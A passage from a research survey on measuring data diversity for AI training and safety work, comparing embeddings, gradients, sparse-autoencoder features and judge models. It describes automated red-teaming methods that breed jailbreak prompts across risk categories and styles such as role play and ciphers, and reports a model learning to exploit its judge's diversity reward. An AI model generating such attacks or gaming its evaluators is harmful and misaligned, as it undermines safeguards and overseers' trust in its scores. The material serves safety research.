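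These results are also the best evidence in this area that embeddings carry information about where models fail, and that failures partly cluster in regions of the embedding space. But the signal is limited. In the top tenth of Broadwater and Broadwater's best ranking of prompts for Qwen, 41 percent failed at least once in 150 attempts, and the rest passed every time. For Qwen, text features such as wording and structure worked about as well on their own as embeddings did. The automated grader agreed with a human on only 80 percent of a sample of answers.

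A developer can combine the two approaches by first spreading tests out and then testing more densely around whatever fails. Yoon and colleagues tried a mild version of this by measuring distance only from tests that the model had passed, so the program no longer avoided tests close to known failures. With compression distance, this found failures sooner on 32 of the 46 tasks, although the average gain was only about 1 percent.

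### Choosing questions by how models answer

Another option is to ignore the similarity of the questions. Rubinstein, Raible and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO*, argue that a small evaluation set doesn't need diverse questions, only questions that draw diverse answers from models. They run a group of models on the full benchmark and score each question by

H(average prediction) − average of H(each model's prediction),

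where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If one model is certain to refuse a request and another is certain to answer it, the average prediction is evenly split and the score is log 2, or about 0.69. If both models are equally unsure, the score is 0, because the uncertainty lies within each model and not between them.

Keeping the questions with the most disagreement and training a simple predictor on the models' answers to them cut the compute needed to run MMLU by 99.3 percent. The estimated scores were off by an average of 1.07 percentage points. However, selecting by disagreement can keep both a question and its near-duplicate if models disagree about each of them, however close their embeddings are.

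Rubinstein and colleagues' method is designed to estimate scores, and it would need a change before it could serve as a safety filter. If every model gives the same dangerous answer to a question, the question scores 0 for disagreement and the rule drops it, so a safety benchmark would have to keep those questions separately. The method also scores each question on its own, so it could fill a small set with copies of one disputed request.

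## Do gradients or interpretable features measure difference better?

When examples are meant for training, developers can compare how each one would change the model, which is closer to their purpose than comparing embeddings. Two maths problems about trading cards may need different methods, while a problem about lemons may teach the same method as one of them. Some researchers use gradients to measure each example's effect on the model. Others still use the model's activations but split them into features that people can interpret.

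### Comparing examples by what they would teach

The gradient of a model's loss has one number for each of the model's weights, and training moves the weights a small step against it. If a model with weights θ trains on example z with step size η, its new weights are θ′ = θ − η∇ℓ(z). For a small step, the loss on another example z′ changes by roughly its own gradient times the movement of the weights, so it falls by about

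ℓ(z′; θ) − ℓ(z′; θ′) ≈ η ∇ℓ(z) · ∇ℓ(z′).

A positive dot product between two examples' gradients means that training on one helps with the other, a negative one means that it hurts, and zero means that it makes little difference. Examples whose gradients point the same way are therefore redundant as training data, even if they look different.

Jung, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Prismatic Synthesis*, built a diversity score called G-Vendi on this idea:

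1. A small proxy model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, processes each problem with its answer. The program computes the gradient of −log P(answer | problem) and scales it to length 1.
2. That gradient has about half a billion numbers. Multiplying it by a random matrix of 1s and −1s reduces it to 1,024 numbers and roughly preserves the dot products, with a typical error of about 0.03.
3. The program calculates the Vendi score from the dot products, which gives an effective number of distinct updates.

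*Spokes* (2026) applies the score to pretraining data, arguing that updates at right angles to one another interfere less and each add more information.

### The evidence from reasoning tasks

To test G-Vendi, Jung and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write 1.5 million maths problems and as many examples of natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They drew 300 subsets, making some varied and others repetitive, and trained a small model on each. They then compared each subset's diversity with the trained model's performance on seven benchmarks unlike the training data. These are the rank correlations:

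| Measure of diversity | Maths | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| G-Vendi | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Variety of reasoning skills, as labelled by a language model | 0.81 | not tested |
| Vendi score with the encoder gte-Qwen-7B-Instruct | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Mean pairwise distance with the same encoder | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Variety of word pairs | 0.74 | 0.66 |

G-Vendi did best on both tasks, using a proxy model one-fourteenth the size of the encoder. The embedding scores were also useful, and on inference they were not far behind. All the correlations depend on the subsets being similar in quality, and these subsets came from the same generator. Jung and colleagues warn against using G-Vendi alone to compare datasets from different sources.

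A second experiment compared the two kinds of score. The researchers generated two collections of 100,000 maths problems by giving the generator sample problems to imitate and a persona to write for. One collection used many sample problems and few personas, so it varied in reasoning. The other used few sample problems and many personas, so it varied in topic and phrasing.

| | Varied reasoning | Varied personas |
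|---|---|---|
| Sample problems | 10,000 | 100 |
| Personas | 100 | 10,000 |
| Benchmark performance, training on 10,000 | 54.8 | 38.2 |
| G-Vendi, 10,000 | 63.2 | 51.9 |
| Embedding Vendi score, 10,000 | 22.0 | 24.5 |
| Benchmark performance, training on 50,000 | 63.5 | 42.1 |
| G-Vendi, 50,000 | 103.6 | about 88 |
| Embedding Vendi score, 50,000 | 30.8 | 31.2 |

At 10,000 examples, the embedding score ranked the wrong collection first. At 50,000, the two collections' embedding scores were within one standard deviation of each other, even though performance was 50% higher with the better collection.

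Individual problems show why. For a problem about three children's Pokémon cards, the nearest neighbour by embedding was another problem about Pokémon cards. The nearest neighbour by gradient was a problem about lemons with a similar chain of "more than" and "times as many" steps. The gradient match is better for teaching arithmetic, but in safety data, gradients could treat similarly worded refusals on different subjects as the same. Filtering on the difference between two responses can have the same problem.

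Jung and colleagues also used gradients to generate data. Their method clusters existing examples by gradient, has a language model write new ones, and keeps only those that fall in sparsely filled clusters. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on a million of the resulting problems averaged 75.3 percent on seven maths benchmarks, compared with 72.8 percent for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained on the output of a much larger model. With plain or persona-based generation, improvement levelled off at 50,000 to 100,000 problems. Neither of those baselines filtered by embedding, so the comparison is stronger evidence for diversifying the data than for using gradients to do it.

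### Opposite lessons can count as duplicates

A gradient depends on the answer as well as the prompt, which should help with contrast pairs. In the simple reward model from the phone example, training to help and training to refuse move the weights in opposite directions, so the gradients of the two examples have a cosine of −0.96 instead of 0.96. A filter that removes examples with similar gradients would keep both.

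G-Vendi loses this advantage, because reversing the sign of a gradient doesn't change the eigenvalues from which it is calculated:

| Two examples | Cosine of their gradients | G-Vendi | Spread around the average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copies with the same answer | 0.96 | 1.10 | 0.02 |
| Contrast pair with opposite answers | −0.96 | 1.10 | 0.98 |
| Unrelated examples | 0 | 2.00 | 0.50 |

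In this simple model, a developer could reverse every answer in the dataset, or any half of them, without changing its G-Vendi score. Longer answers would rarely produce exactly opposite gradients, since a refusal and a set of instructions differ in most of their words. The problem is likely to be worst for data with one-word answers, such as "yes" and "no".

The last column shows gradient spread, the average squared distance of the gradients from their mean, which keeps the sign. In *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals*, Jiao and Xiong (2026) used it to predict when scoring examples one at a time would misjudge a group. They measured a group's true value by training a model with and without it. Gradient spread had a rank correlation of 0.58 to 0.63 with the gap between that value and the average single-example score, compared with at most 0.48 for an ordinary Vendi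 score and 0.57 for a measure based on file compression.

They also tried using the measure to choose which groups to put through the resource-intensive test. Testing the fifth of groups with the greatest gradient spread found 75 percent of the most valuable tenth, compared with 44 percent for the Vendi score and 20 percent for a random choice. The experiments used pretraining and reasoning data. They also show that gradient diversity isn't always good, because widely spread gradients can mean that examples cancel one another out. That cancellation is useful in a contrast pair, but two contradictory labels for the same prompt would also produce it.

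### Do gradients reveal anything about safety?

The best safety evidence comes from searching for harmful influences on training, which is a different task from measuring diversity. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) studied models that gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming after being trained on insecure code. The code shares no obvious content with those answers, so comparing topics would not connect them.

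Researchers scored 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones by how well each example's gradient aligned with the gradients of the model's harmful answers. When insecure and secure examples were paired at random, the insecure one scored higher in 86.5 percent of pairs for a version of Mistral Small but only 60.4 percent for a version of Qwen-Coder, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The researchers computed these gradients in models that had already become misaligned, so the result is better evidence that gradients can help trace a known problem than that they can help prevent one.

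Their second experiment was preventive. They used Qwen3 0.6B to compute gradients for all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning collection, and for 43,469 unsafe responses from another dataset. They removed the fifth of Tulu 3 that aligned best with the unsafe responses and trained three models on the rest. The table shows how often an automated attack then succeeded:

| Training data | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B |
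|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7% | 38% | 48% |
| A fifth removed by a judge model's safety ratings | 47.3% | 39% | 46% |
| A fifth removed by gradient | 37% | 30% | 41% |

Gradient filtering also beat random removal and an earlier gradient method, and it gave the lowest success rates for an attack spread over several turns of conversation. Models trained on the filtered data usually performed close to those trained on all the data, both on general tasks and on a test of needless refusals, so the safety gain doesn't seem to come from refusing more requests of every kind.

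This is good evidence that gradients contain safety information that the judge's ratings of the text didn't capture. But the method can only search for dangers that appear in its collection of known unsafe responses. Reddy and colleagues also found that gradients don't always transfer from one model's responses to another's. They didn't test the obvious alternative of removing the examples whose embeddings are closest to those of the same unsafe responses.

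A case study in *LoRIF* (2026) comes closer to that comparison. Two gradient methods ranked one training example in OLMo-3-7B's data as the most influential for many queries, but a search by similarity between the model's internal representations did not retrieve it. In the example, the assistant raises safety concerns about a request for discriminatory writing, adds a disclaimer and then complies. The researchers were looking for cases where the methods disagreed, so the result shows that such cases exist but not how common they are.

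### Splitting activations into features

Sparse autoencoders offer another alternative to embeddings. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activation vector x from a few entries in a long dictionary:

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₖdₖ.

Each dⱼ is a fixed direction, each zⱼ measures how strongly feature j is active, and b is a constant. Training reduces the reconstruction error while forcing nearly all the z values to zero. As *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains, this constraint encourages each feature to stand for one specific concept. People or language models can then label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

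With such a dictionary, a program can measure coverage by counting features. *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder* (Yang, Nie and colleagues, Meta, 2025) trains a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It tests two selection rules, both of which go through the examples from longest instruction to shortest. The new-feature rule keeps an example if it activates at least one feature that no earlier choice activated. The overlap rule keeps an example if it activates less than 80 percent of the features covered so far.

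They trained Llama-2-13B on the selected examples and measured how many specific instructions it followed, such as using a given keyword:

| Selection method | 3,000 from Alpaca | 3,000 from WizardLM | 5,000 from WizardLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine filter on Llama-3-8B embeddings | 36.5% | 44.5% | 46.4% |
| Variety of labelled intentions | 35.3% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Longest instructions | 43.3% | 45.1% | 47.7% |
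| New-feature rule | 43.7% | 51.0% | 48.2% |
| Overlap rule | 42.9% | 44.2% | 48.4% |
| Whole dataset | 48.7% | 52.0% | 52.0% |

The new-feature rule beat the cosine filter in all three columns, by between 2 and 7 percentage points. Much of that advantage may come from length. The number of active features had a correlation of 0.92 with text length, and taking the longest instructions did almost as well in two of the columns. The overlap rule also stops filtering once the covered set is much larger than the number of features in any one example, because no example can then activate 80 percent of it. From that point, the rule accepts examples in order of length. Yang and colleagues left safety to future work, and a preference for length would suit it poorly because a short instruction can mark an important boundary.

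*H-MSAE* (Cui, Cui et al., 2026) addresses several of these weaknesses. Its autoencoder, trained on embeddings from Qwen3-8B, has nested dictionaries of 1,024, 4,096 and 16,384 features. A fine-grained feature also counts towards the broader features that tend to be active alongside it. The method gives less and less weight to further examples of a well-covered feature, weights each example by a separate model's quality scores, and limits how many examples come from each length range.

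They selected 50,000 examples from Tulu 3 and averaged the results of nine benchmarks:

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 50,000 | 43.3 | 55.5 | 57.3 |
| MIG, which combines generated topic tags with quality scores | 45.3 | 57.4 | 60.6 |
| H-MSAE | 46.3 | 58.2 | 61.6 |
| All 939,000 | 44.7 | 57.2 | 56.5 |

Over three training runs, the average gains over MIG were 1.05, 1.56 and 0.62 points for these models, and 0.87 for Mistral-7B. Selection took about 7 hours instead of 37, mainly because a language model didn't have to tag every example.

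The gains are consistent but depend a lot on the quality scores. In a shorter test on the smallest model, removing those scores lowered the average by 1.4 points, while removing the links between fine and broad features lowered it by 0.9. Cui and colleagues didn't test ordinary embeddings with the same quality scores and length quotas, so it's unclear how much the features contributed. None of the nine benchmarks measures whether a model refuses harmful requests.

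Counting which features are present also ignores how strongly they are active. *Follow the Features* (Swift and Psounis, 2026) ranks features by strength and consistency, then picks the examples that express the top ones. With 100 training examples, this method beat two established alternatives in one setting and lost to both in the other. The same four features ranked highest in two datasets, which suggests that the ranking finds what is common to most instruction data. Safety data often matters because it is uncommon, so a rule that favours rare features seems a better starting point for selecting it. *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2026) tests such a rule, mostly on images.

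### Filling in missing features

A feature dictionary can do something that a map of embeddings can't do easily, which is to name what a dataset lacks. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, start with a large reference collection for a task. GPT-4o mini reads the texts that activate each feature and decides whether the feature is relevant. Coverage is then

relevant features active in the dataset / relevant features active in the reference collection.

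For each missing feature, a language model writes new examples, and the program keeps those that activate the feature strongly. In the toxicity task, one such feature responded to questions about robbery and another to requests for help cheating on exams.

The researchers tested this on detecting toxic requests and on reward modelling, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Toxicity detection is scored by average precision, which is higher when toxic requests rank above harmless ones:

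| Training data | Toxicity detection | Reward model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 39.0 | 62.9% |
| Full human-labelled dataset | 49.6 | 71.2% |
| Jung and colleagues' gradient method | 52.1 | 70.7% |
| Best other synthetic method | 58.8 | 72.8% |
| Filling in missing features | 62.6 | 76.2% |

This is direct evidence that feature coverage can improve a safety classifier, and in the toxicity task coverage correlated with performance at 0.95. The size of the gain is less certain, because in a separate comparison of model families the same Llama model improved from 39.0 to only 49.1, about the level of the human-labelled data.

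They also found that when training Qwen2-7B-Instruct to detect toxicity, features from Llama gave better training data than Qwen's own, by 1.6 to 5.1 points depending on which model wrote the examples. A different model's features can evidently reveal gaps that the target model's own features don't.

The method can't identify a danger as missing if its reference collection doesn't include it. GPT-4o mini can also discard an important feature by labelling it irrelevant. Detecting toxic requests is also an easier test than separating harmful requests from similar harmless ones. For example, a feature for questions about robbery might respond equally to someone planning a robbery and a shopkeeper trying to prevent one.

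### What gradients and features still leave out

Sparse autoencoders calculate features from activations, so if a model wrongly gives two different prompts identical activations, their features will be identical too. When the activations differ slightly, the autoencoder can turn the difference into a separate feature that a program can count, but only if its dictionary contains a suitable entry. The entries depend on the dictionary's size. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) shows that larger dictionaries may split concepts into narrower combinations as well as add concepts that smaller ones lack. The same dataset can therefore have good coverage with one dictionary and poor coverage with another.

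Counting features separately also misses combinations. Suppose a dictionary has features for phones, cars, the user's own property and someone else's property. An example about unlocking the user's own phone and one about unlocking someone else's car together activate all four. Examples about unlocking an ex-partner's phone and the user's own car then add no new feature, so the new-feature rule skips them and leaves only one example from each contrast pair.

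Gradients avoid some of these failures because they depend on the answer as well as the prompt, so two prompts that the proxy model can't tell apart still give different gradients if their answers differ. But this makes the comparison only as good as the answers, and new attack prompts or evaluation questions often have no reference answer. The choice of proxy also matters. When Jung and colleagues replaced their proxy with the version of the same model that had no instruction training, the correlation with maths performance fell from 0.90 to 0.77 on sets of 10,000 problems.

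The gradients of long answers have the same dilution problem as pooled embeddings. An answer's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients, so one decisive word among 200 can have little effect on the total. But tokens that the model predicts with confidence, which may include a decisive "not", add almost nothing to the sum. A surprising "not" can therefore count for more in a gradient than in an average of token vectors.

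Some researchers combine the two approaches. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (Jing, Dai and colleagues, 2026) projects gradients onto sparse-autoencoder features to estimate which features an example would change, and uses these estimates to organize training data for mathematical reasoning. Average accuracy rose by 3.1 percent on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. For safety preferences, *SAFER* (2025) finds the features whose activity differs most between preferred and rejected responses, then keeps those that GPT-4o rates as most relevant to safety. A diversity filter could compare examples on those features alone, so that shared topic and wording would no longer hide differences in behaviour, but it would still depend on GPT-4o's ratings to determine which differences matter.

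## Can named categories or a judge model decide what is different?

Gradients and sparse-autoencoder features still depend on a network to determine which differences count. A developer can instead name the kinds of example that matter, such as types of harm or tricks for getting past a refusal, and check that a set contains every kind. If the kinds are too hard to list in advance, a language model or a group of people can compare the examples directly.

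### Keeping the best example of each kind

Quality-diversity search looks for a good example of every kind at once. Its best-known method is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, explain with the example of robot design. The user chooses a score to maximize, such as speed, and a few properties that should vary, such as height and weight. Dividing each property into ranges makes a grid, and each cell keeps the fastest robot found so far with that height and weight. The search starts from random designs and then repeats three steps:

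1. It picks an occupied cell at random and makes a modified copy of the design there.
2. It measures the copy's height, weight and speed.
3. It puts the copy in the matching cell if that cell is empty or holds a slower robot.

A slow, heavy robot survives as long as no other robot of its size is faster, so the search can't converge on a single good design. The method needs only a rule that assigns each design to a cell, not a measure of distance between designs. Researchers usually report coverage, the share of cells that are filled, and the QD-score, the sum of the scores in all the cells.

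Mouret and Clune say that the designs in a grid are diverse "at least according to the dimensions of the feature space", but the designs can be alike in every other way. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) argued in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that the best designs in different cells are likely to have much in common, so a full grid could consist largely of variations on one idea.

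### Filling a grid with attacks

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied MAP-Elites to red-teaming. Its grid has 100 cells, one for each combination of ten risk categories, such as self-harm and fraud, and ten attack styles, such as role play and misspellings.

At each step, the program takes an existing attack and picks a destination cell, favoring cells whose current attack is weak. Llama 2 70B rewrites the attack first to fit the destination's risk category and then to fit its style. The program discards the new attack if it shares too much wording with the original. Otherwise, the target model answers the new attack, and a judge model compares that answer with the one produced by the destination's current attack. The program keeps the attack that produced the more harmful answer in the cell.

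After 2,000 steps, about 92 percent of the attacks in the grid worked against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, with GPT-4 as the judge. These targets are now old, but two of the follow-up experiments have results that apply to grids in general.

In the first, Samvelyan and colleagues removed the check on wording. The attack success rate rose from 92 to 99 percent, while Self-BLEU, which measures overlapping wording, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The search had found some effective prompts and copied them from cell to cell with small changes. Such copies can reveal a weakness that cuts across categories, but a coverage score counts them as different kinds of attack, so the grid had produced false splits. Preventing these splits required a simple comparison of wording, which the grid was supposed to improve on.

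In the second experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 2-chat 7B to refuse 1,200 attacks from 12 filled grids. The attack success rate on 300 attacks from three other grids fell from 92 to 0.3 percent. When they ran the whole search again on the fine-tuned model, the success rate reached 39 percent. The new attacks belonged to the same named categories as the training data, so much of the remaining weakness was in cells the data had already covered.

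### Training attackers on the grid

Rainbow Teaming improves individual prompts, whereas *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) trains models to write prompts. Its grid has 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles, or 154 cells. It divides the styles among four attackers, all based on the small model GPT-2. Every 400 training steps, it reassigns the styles, favouring the attackers that already produce them most often.

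The program gives an attacker a category c and a style s. The reward for the attack x it writes is the average, over the target's answers, of

P(category is c) × P(style is s) × P(answer is unsafe).

Llama-Guard-3-8B estimates the first and third probabilities, and a general-purpose language model estimates the second. Suppose the answer is unsafe with probability 0.9, the attack is in the requested style with probability 0.1, and the answer is in the right category with probability 0.8. The reward is their product, 0.072, so an attacker gains little by repeating one style when the program specifies another.

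The paper argues that attacks can have distant embeddings without being different. This problem applies to the store of past attacks that such systems learn from. An earlier method, based on a training technique called GFlowNets, adds a new attack to the store only if its wording and embedding are far enough from those already there. The right threshold is hard to find, so *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* keeps a separate store for each cell instead.

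The table gives the share of the 154 cells that each method filled:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 58% | 58% | 68% |
| GFlowNets | 74% | 75% | 80% |
| Supervised training with the cell named in the instruction | 75% | 83% | 82% |
| *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* | 96% | 98% | 98% |

Averaged over the three targets, the method's coverage was 27.63 percent (about 21 percentage points) higher than that of GFlowNets. But the method, unlike GFlowNets, trains on the grid that defines the score. The third row shows the effect of this difference, since an attacker trained only to follow instructions naming a cell, without reinforcement learning, matched or beat GFlowNets on coverage.

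Coverage also counts a cell as filled whether or not its attack works. Dividing each QD-score by the number of filled cells gives the average harm score of the attacks in them. For Llama-3.1-8B, this average is 0.69 with *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* and 0.70 with GFlowNets. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* has a slightly lower average than GFlowNets for Gemma and a slightly higher one for Qwen. The attacks are about equally strong, so nearly all of the improvement in QD-score comes from filling more cells.

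The attackers might have learned to exploit the model that judges style, so the researchers had a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, label the styles again. The QD-scores of *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* fell by 6, 2 and 10 percent on the three targets. Those of GFlowNets, which never received a reward for style, fell by 11, 4 and 9 percent. The attackers therefore don't seem to have exploited the style judge. The check didn't cover the risk categories or the harm scores, for which Llama Guard was used in both training and evaluation.

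### What the categories leave out

A grid can only record differences that someone has named. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) also uses MAP-Elites, but its axes are the attack's strategy and its encoding, such as a simple cipher. Gemini 2.0 Flash was vulnerable to direct requests in cipher, while GPT-4o-mini was vulnerable to hypothetical and multi-turn framing. None of the 11 styles in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* is a cipher, so a search on that grid could reach 100 percent coverage without trying one.

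Adding an axis for every difference that might matter soon becomes impractical. Ten languages and five encodings would turn 154 cells into 7,700.

Broad categories also hide variety. In Llama Guard's list, "non-violent crimes" includes labour trafficking, money laundering, arson and hacking. A grid that keeps one attack per cell can hold only one of these for each style, and the search will keep whichever gets the most harmful answer. That suits a search for the worst case, but it discards weaker attacks that might expose a separate fault. It also rules out contrast pairs, such as a question about unlocking the user's own phone and one about unlocking an ex-partner's phone. The two could easily share a category and a style, and the grid would never keep the harmless one.

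Each example then has to be assigned to a cell. Samvelyan and colleagues choose the cell in advance because a classifier could get it wrong. An attack can still end up under the wrong label if the model that rewrites it doesn't produce the requested style.

For some material, no single list of categories fits every example. A geometry problem and a counting problem have different possible solutions, so "different method" means something different for each. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore made a separate list of strategies for each of 80 competition problems. They grouped published human solutions into 217 strategies, then asked four leading models to solve each problem in several ways. The models found 50 valid strategies that weren't on the lists.

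The labelling also took a lot of work. Two language models coded 924 solutions, and people had to settle disagreements on 184 of them. In a sample where the two models agreed on a strategy, people chose the same one only 84.7 percent of the time. The figure for whether a solution was valid was 99.6 percent, so validity is evidently much easier to judge than whether two methods are the same.

### Asking a judge about the method behind the wording

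Another option is to give a judge model a definition of "different" and let it group the examples without a fixed list of categories. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, June 2026) is the most thorough test of this, using mathematical solutions. It counts two correct solutions as different approaches if they use different mathematical tools, set the problem up differently or view it differently, such as in terms of coordinates instead of shapes.

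To get human answers for comparison, the researchers had 17 people with engineering-related degrees label 80 pairs of solutions to 20 problems as the same approach or different ones. Two people labelled each pair. They agreed on 80 percent of the pairs, and the researchers settled the rest. Agreement was 91 percent for algebra but 67 percent for geometry and for counting and probability.

Lee and colleagues compared these labels with the overlap of neighbouring word pairs and with cosine distance, using the encoder Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Both measures sometimes placed solutions with the same approach further apart than solutions with different ones. The study traces the errors to two causes:

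- Shared scaffolding is material that most correct solutions contain whatever their approach, such as the restated conditions and the format of the answer. On the median problem, an average word of a solution appeared in about 61 percent of the correct solutions. Both measures separated approaches much less well on the problems with more overlap.
- Paraphrase changes the wording or notation but keeps the approach. Small local rewordings were enough to push solutions with the same approach further apart than the original solutions with different approaches.

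Scaffolding makes different things look alike, and paraphrase makes like things look different, so no threshold can correct for both.

The judge, GPT-5.2, sorts the correct solutions to a problem into groups by approach. It matched the human labels on 85 percent of the 80 pairs. It made only 2 mistakes on the 64 pairs where the two annotators had agreed, but 10 on the 16 pairs where they had disagreed, which is no better than guessing. The judge is therefore a good substitute for people in clear cases but a poor one in borderline cases, although the error rate on those is uncertain because there were only 16. Claude Sonnet 5 also matched 85 percent of the labels, but made more mistakes on the clear pairs.

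Lee and colleagues tested five diversity measures on many more solutions, using the judge's groups as the standard. Each test compared two sets of four solutions to the same problem, where one set had one more approach than the other. All five measures did well when the sets had one and two approaches. Their concordance, which is how often a measure gives the more varied set the higher score, fell substantially when the sets had two and three approaches, or three and four. The result held for four other encoders.

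Part of that fall happens because mean pairwise distance levels off as sets grow more varied. Among four solutions, a second approach makes four of the six pairs differ, but each further approach adds only one more such pair. But the measures also made errors on single pairs, where cosine distance was the weakest of the three tested. An embedding score can detect that a model always solves a problem the same way, but it is a poor guide to whether an already varied set has become more varied.

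### What training does to the number of approaches

The same study measured what happens when diversity becomes part of a model's training. Lee and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on maths problems for 100 steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewarded only correct answers. Three other versions added a reward for spread-out embeddings, for varied wording or for distinct equations. The judge then counted the approaches in every 16 correct solutions:

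| Training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 | 1.96 |
| Correct answers only | 1.79 | 1.76 |
| With a reward for embedding diversity | 1.85 | 1.51 |
| With a reward for varied wording | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| With a reward for distinct equations | 1.88 | 1.57 |

Every kind of training reduced the number of approaches. In the 7B model, the embedding reward roughly doubled that reduction. In the 3B model, it did slightly better than ordinary training, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers repeated the training with three random seeds, where the averages were 1.69 with the reward and 1.71 without it. So it's fair to conclude that the reward didn't protect variety of approach and may have harmed it in the larger model.

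The rewards for varied wording and equations did raise the scores they targeted. But Lee and colleagues found that 80.6 percent of the gain in varied wording between steps 25 and 100 came from solutions that used the same approach. The model had learned to write up the same method in more ways, much as attackers rewarded for novelty can disguise the same trick.

The missing approaches are useful in practice. GPT-4o-mini solved each problem 16 times, and its most common answer counted as final. Accuracy was 65.2 percent when all 16 solutions used one approach and 71.6 percent when they were divided among four approaches.

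### Turning the judge's verdict into a reward

If embeddings reward the wrong kind of variety, training could instead reward variety as measured by the judge. Lee and colleagues tried this on the 3B model. GPT-5.2 would have been expensive to run throughout training, so they used a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with the same instructions. In the main version, each correct solution earned a bonus of 1/√n, where n is the number of solutions in its group. Eight correct solutions earn 2.8 in total if they are all in one group and 5.7 if they are split evenly among four.

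They scored the result with both judges, of which only Qwen had supplied the reward:

| Training | Approaches according to Qwen | Approaches according to GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.03 | 2.30 |
| Correct answers only | 1.70 | 1.79 |
| With the judge's reward, main version | 1.66 | 1.43 |
| With the judge's reward, two other formulas | 1.71 and 1.79 | 1.49 and 1.50 |

GPT-5.2 counted fewer approaches in all three versions than in the model trained without a diversity reward. In the main version, GPT-5.2's count fell by 38 percent during training, but Qwen's fell by only 18 percent. The model had learned to produce solutions that Qwen put in separate groups but GPT-5.2, an independent judge, did not.

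The 85 percent agreement with people was measured for GPT-5.2, which was never used to provide the reward, so the experiment doesn't show that training can fool a judge of that quality. It used one small model and one open judge, and a stronger judge might take longer to fool. But agreement with people on ordinary solutions is weak evidence of how a judge will perform under training, and the same is true of any other measure.

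A judge can still be sound for assessment if its errors are about equally common in every model's solutions, because they then raise all the scores by a similar amount and leave their order unchanged. When the judge's verdicts are used as a reward, training favors solutions that trigger its errors, so the errors become more common. The same happens with an encoder's false splits under a novelty reward. The original test of the judge used solutions that nobody had written to influence it.

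The two judges' counts show this. Before training, GPT-5.2 counted 0.27 more approaches than Qwen did. After training for correct answers only, it still counted 0.08 more, but after training on Qwen's verdicts, it counted 0.23 fewer.

Samvelyan and colleagues met the same problem when judging harm. In one version of their search, an attack replaced the one in its cell if Llama Guard gave it a higher score, rather than if a judge preferred it in a comparison. Attacks from this version succeeded more often according to Llama Guard but less often according to GPT-4 than those from the comparison version. The score also had a maximum, so the search stopped improving once attacks reached it, while the comparisons kept finding better ones. Comparing two answers worked better than a fixed score in that test, though it didn't remove the problem.

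### Learning the differences from human comparisons

People often can't define the differences they care about but can say which of two things is more like a third. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, use such answers to learn the axes of a grid. A network reduces each item to a short vector z. If a person says that item 1 is more like item 2 than item 3, training lowers

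max(0, m + D(z₁, z₂) − D(z₁, z₃)),

where D is the distance between two vectors and m is a margin. This loss reaches zero once item 3 is further from item 1 than item 2 is, by at least m. The dimensions of z then become the axes of a MAP-Elites grid. As the search discovers new kinds of item, the method collects more comparisons and adjusts the axes.

Ding and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm, where the right axes were the two coordinates of the arm's tip. The search reached 77.3 percent of the possible positions with axes learned from comparisons, 79.5 percent with the true coordinates, and at most 63.2 percent with axes learned without comparisons. But the final grid kept only 59.9 percent of the positions, so the learned axes still merged many that the true ones would have separated. A program answered each comparison question from the true coordinates, so the test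 did not include the disagreement and inconsistency of human annotators.

They also applied the method to the image generator Stable Diffusion, using DreamSim, a model trained on human judgments of similarity, to answer the questions. In a blind comparison, people found the resulting images more diverse 66.7 percent of the time and the generator's ordinary images more diverse 24.8 percent. So optimizing against a model of human judgment doesn't always lead to exploitation. This may be because the search changed only the generator's inputs, whereas Lee and colleagues changed the weights of the model that wrote the solutions.

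The main obstacle is the number of comparisons. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2023) uses questions of a similar form: of three items, which two are most alike and which two differ most? Its method used 25,000 of these questions to learn how simulated robots differ in their use of each foot, and again a program answered them. At 30 seconds per question, a person would need about 208 hours to answer them all. Questions about long agent transcripts might take five minutes each, or more than 2,000 hours in total. A model trained on a fixed set of human answers, such as DreamSim, can answer the questions instead of people, but this reintroduces a judge that training might exploit.

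Neither method has been tested on safety data, where the question would need careful wording. A person asked to pick the instruction more like "withhold the study drug" might well choose "administer the study drug" over an instruction to stop some other treatment, because both instructions concern the same drug. The developer would have to ask which instruction calls for the same behaviour in order to learn axes that keep contrast pairs apart.

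## How can a diversity measure be tested before it is relied on?

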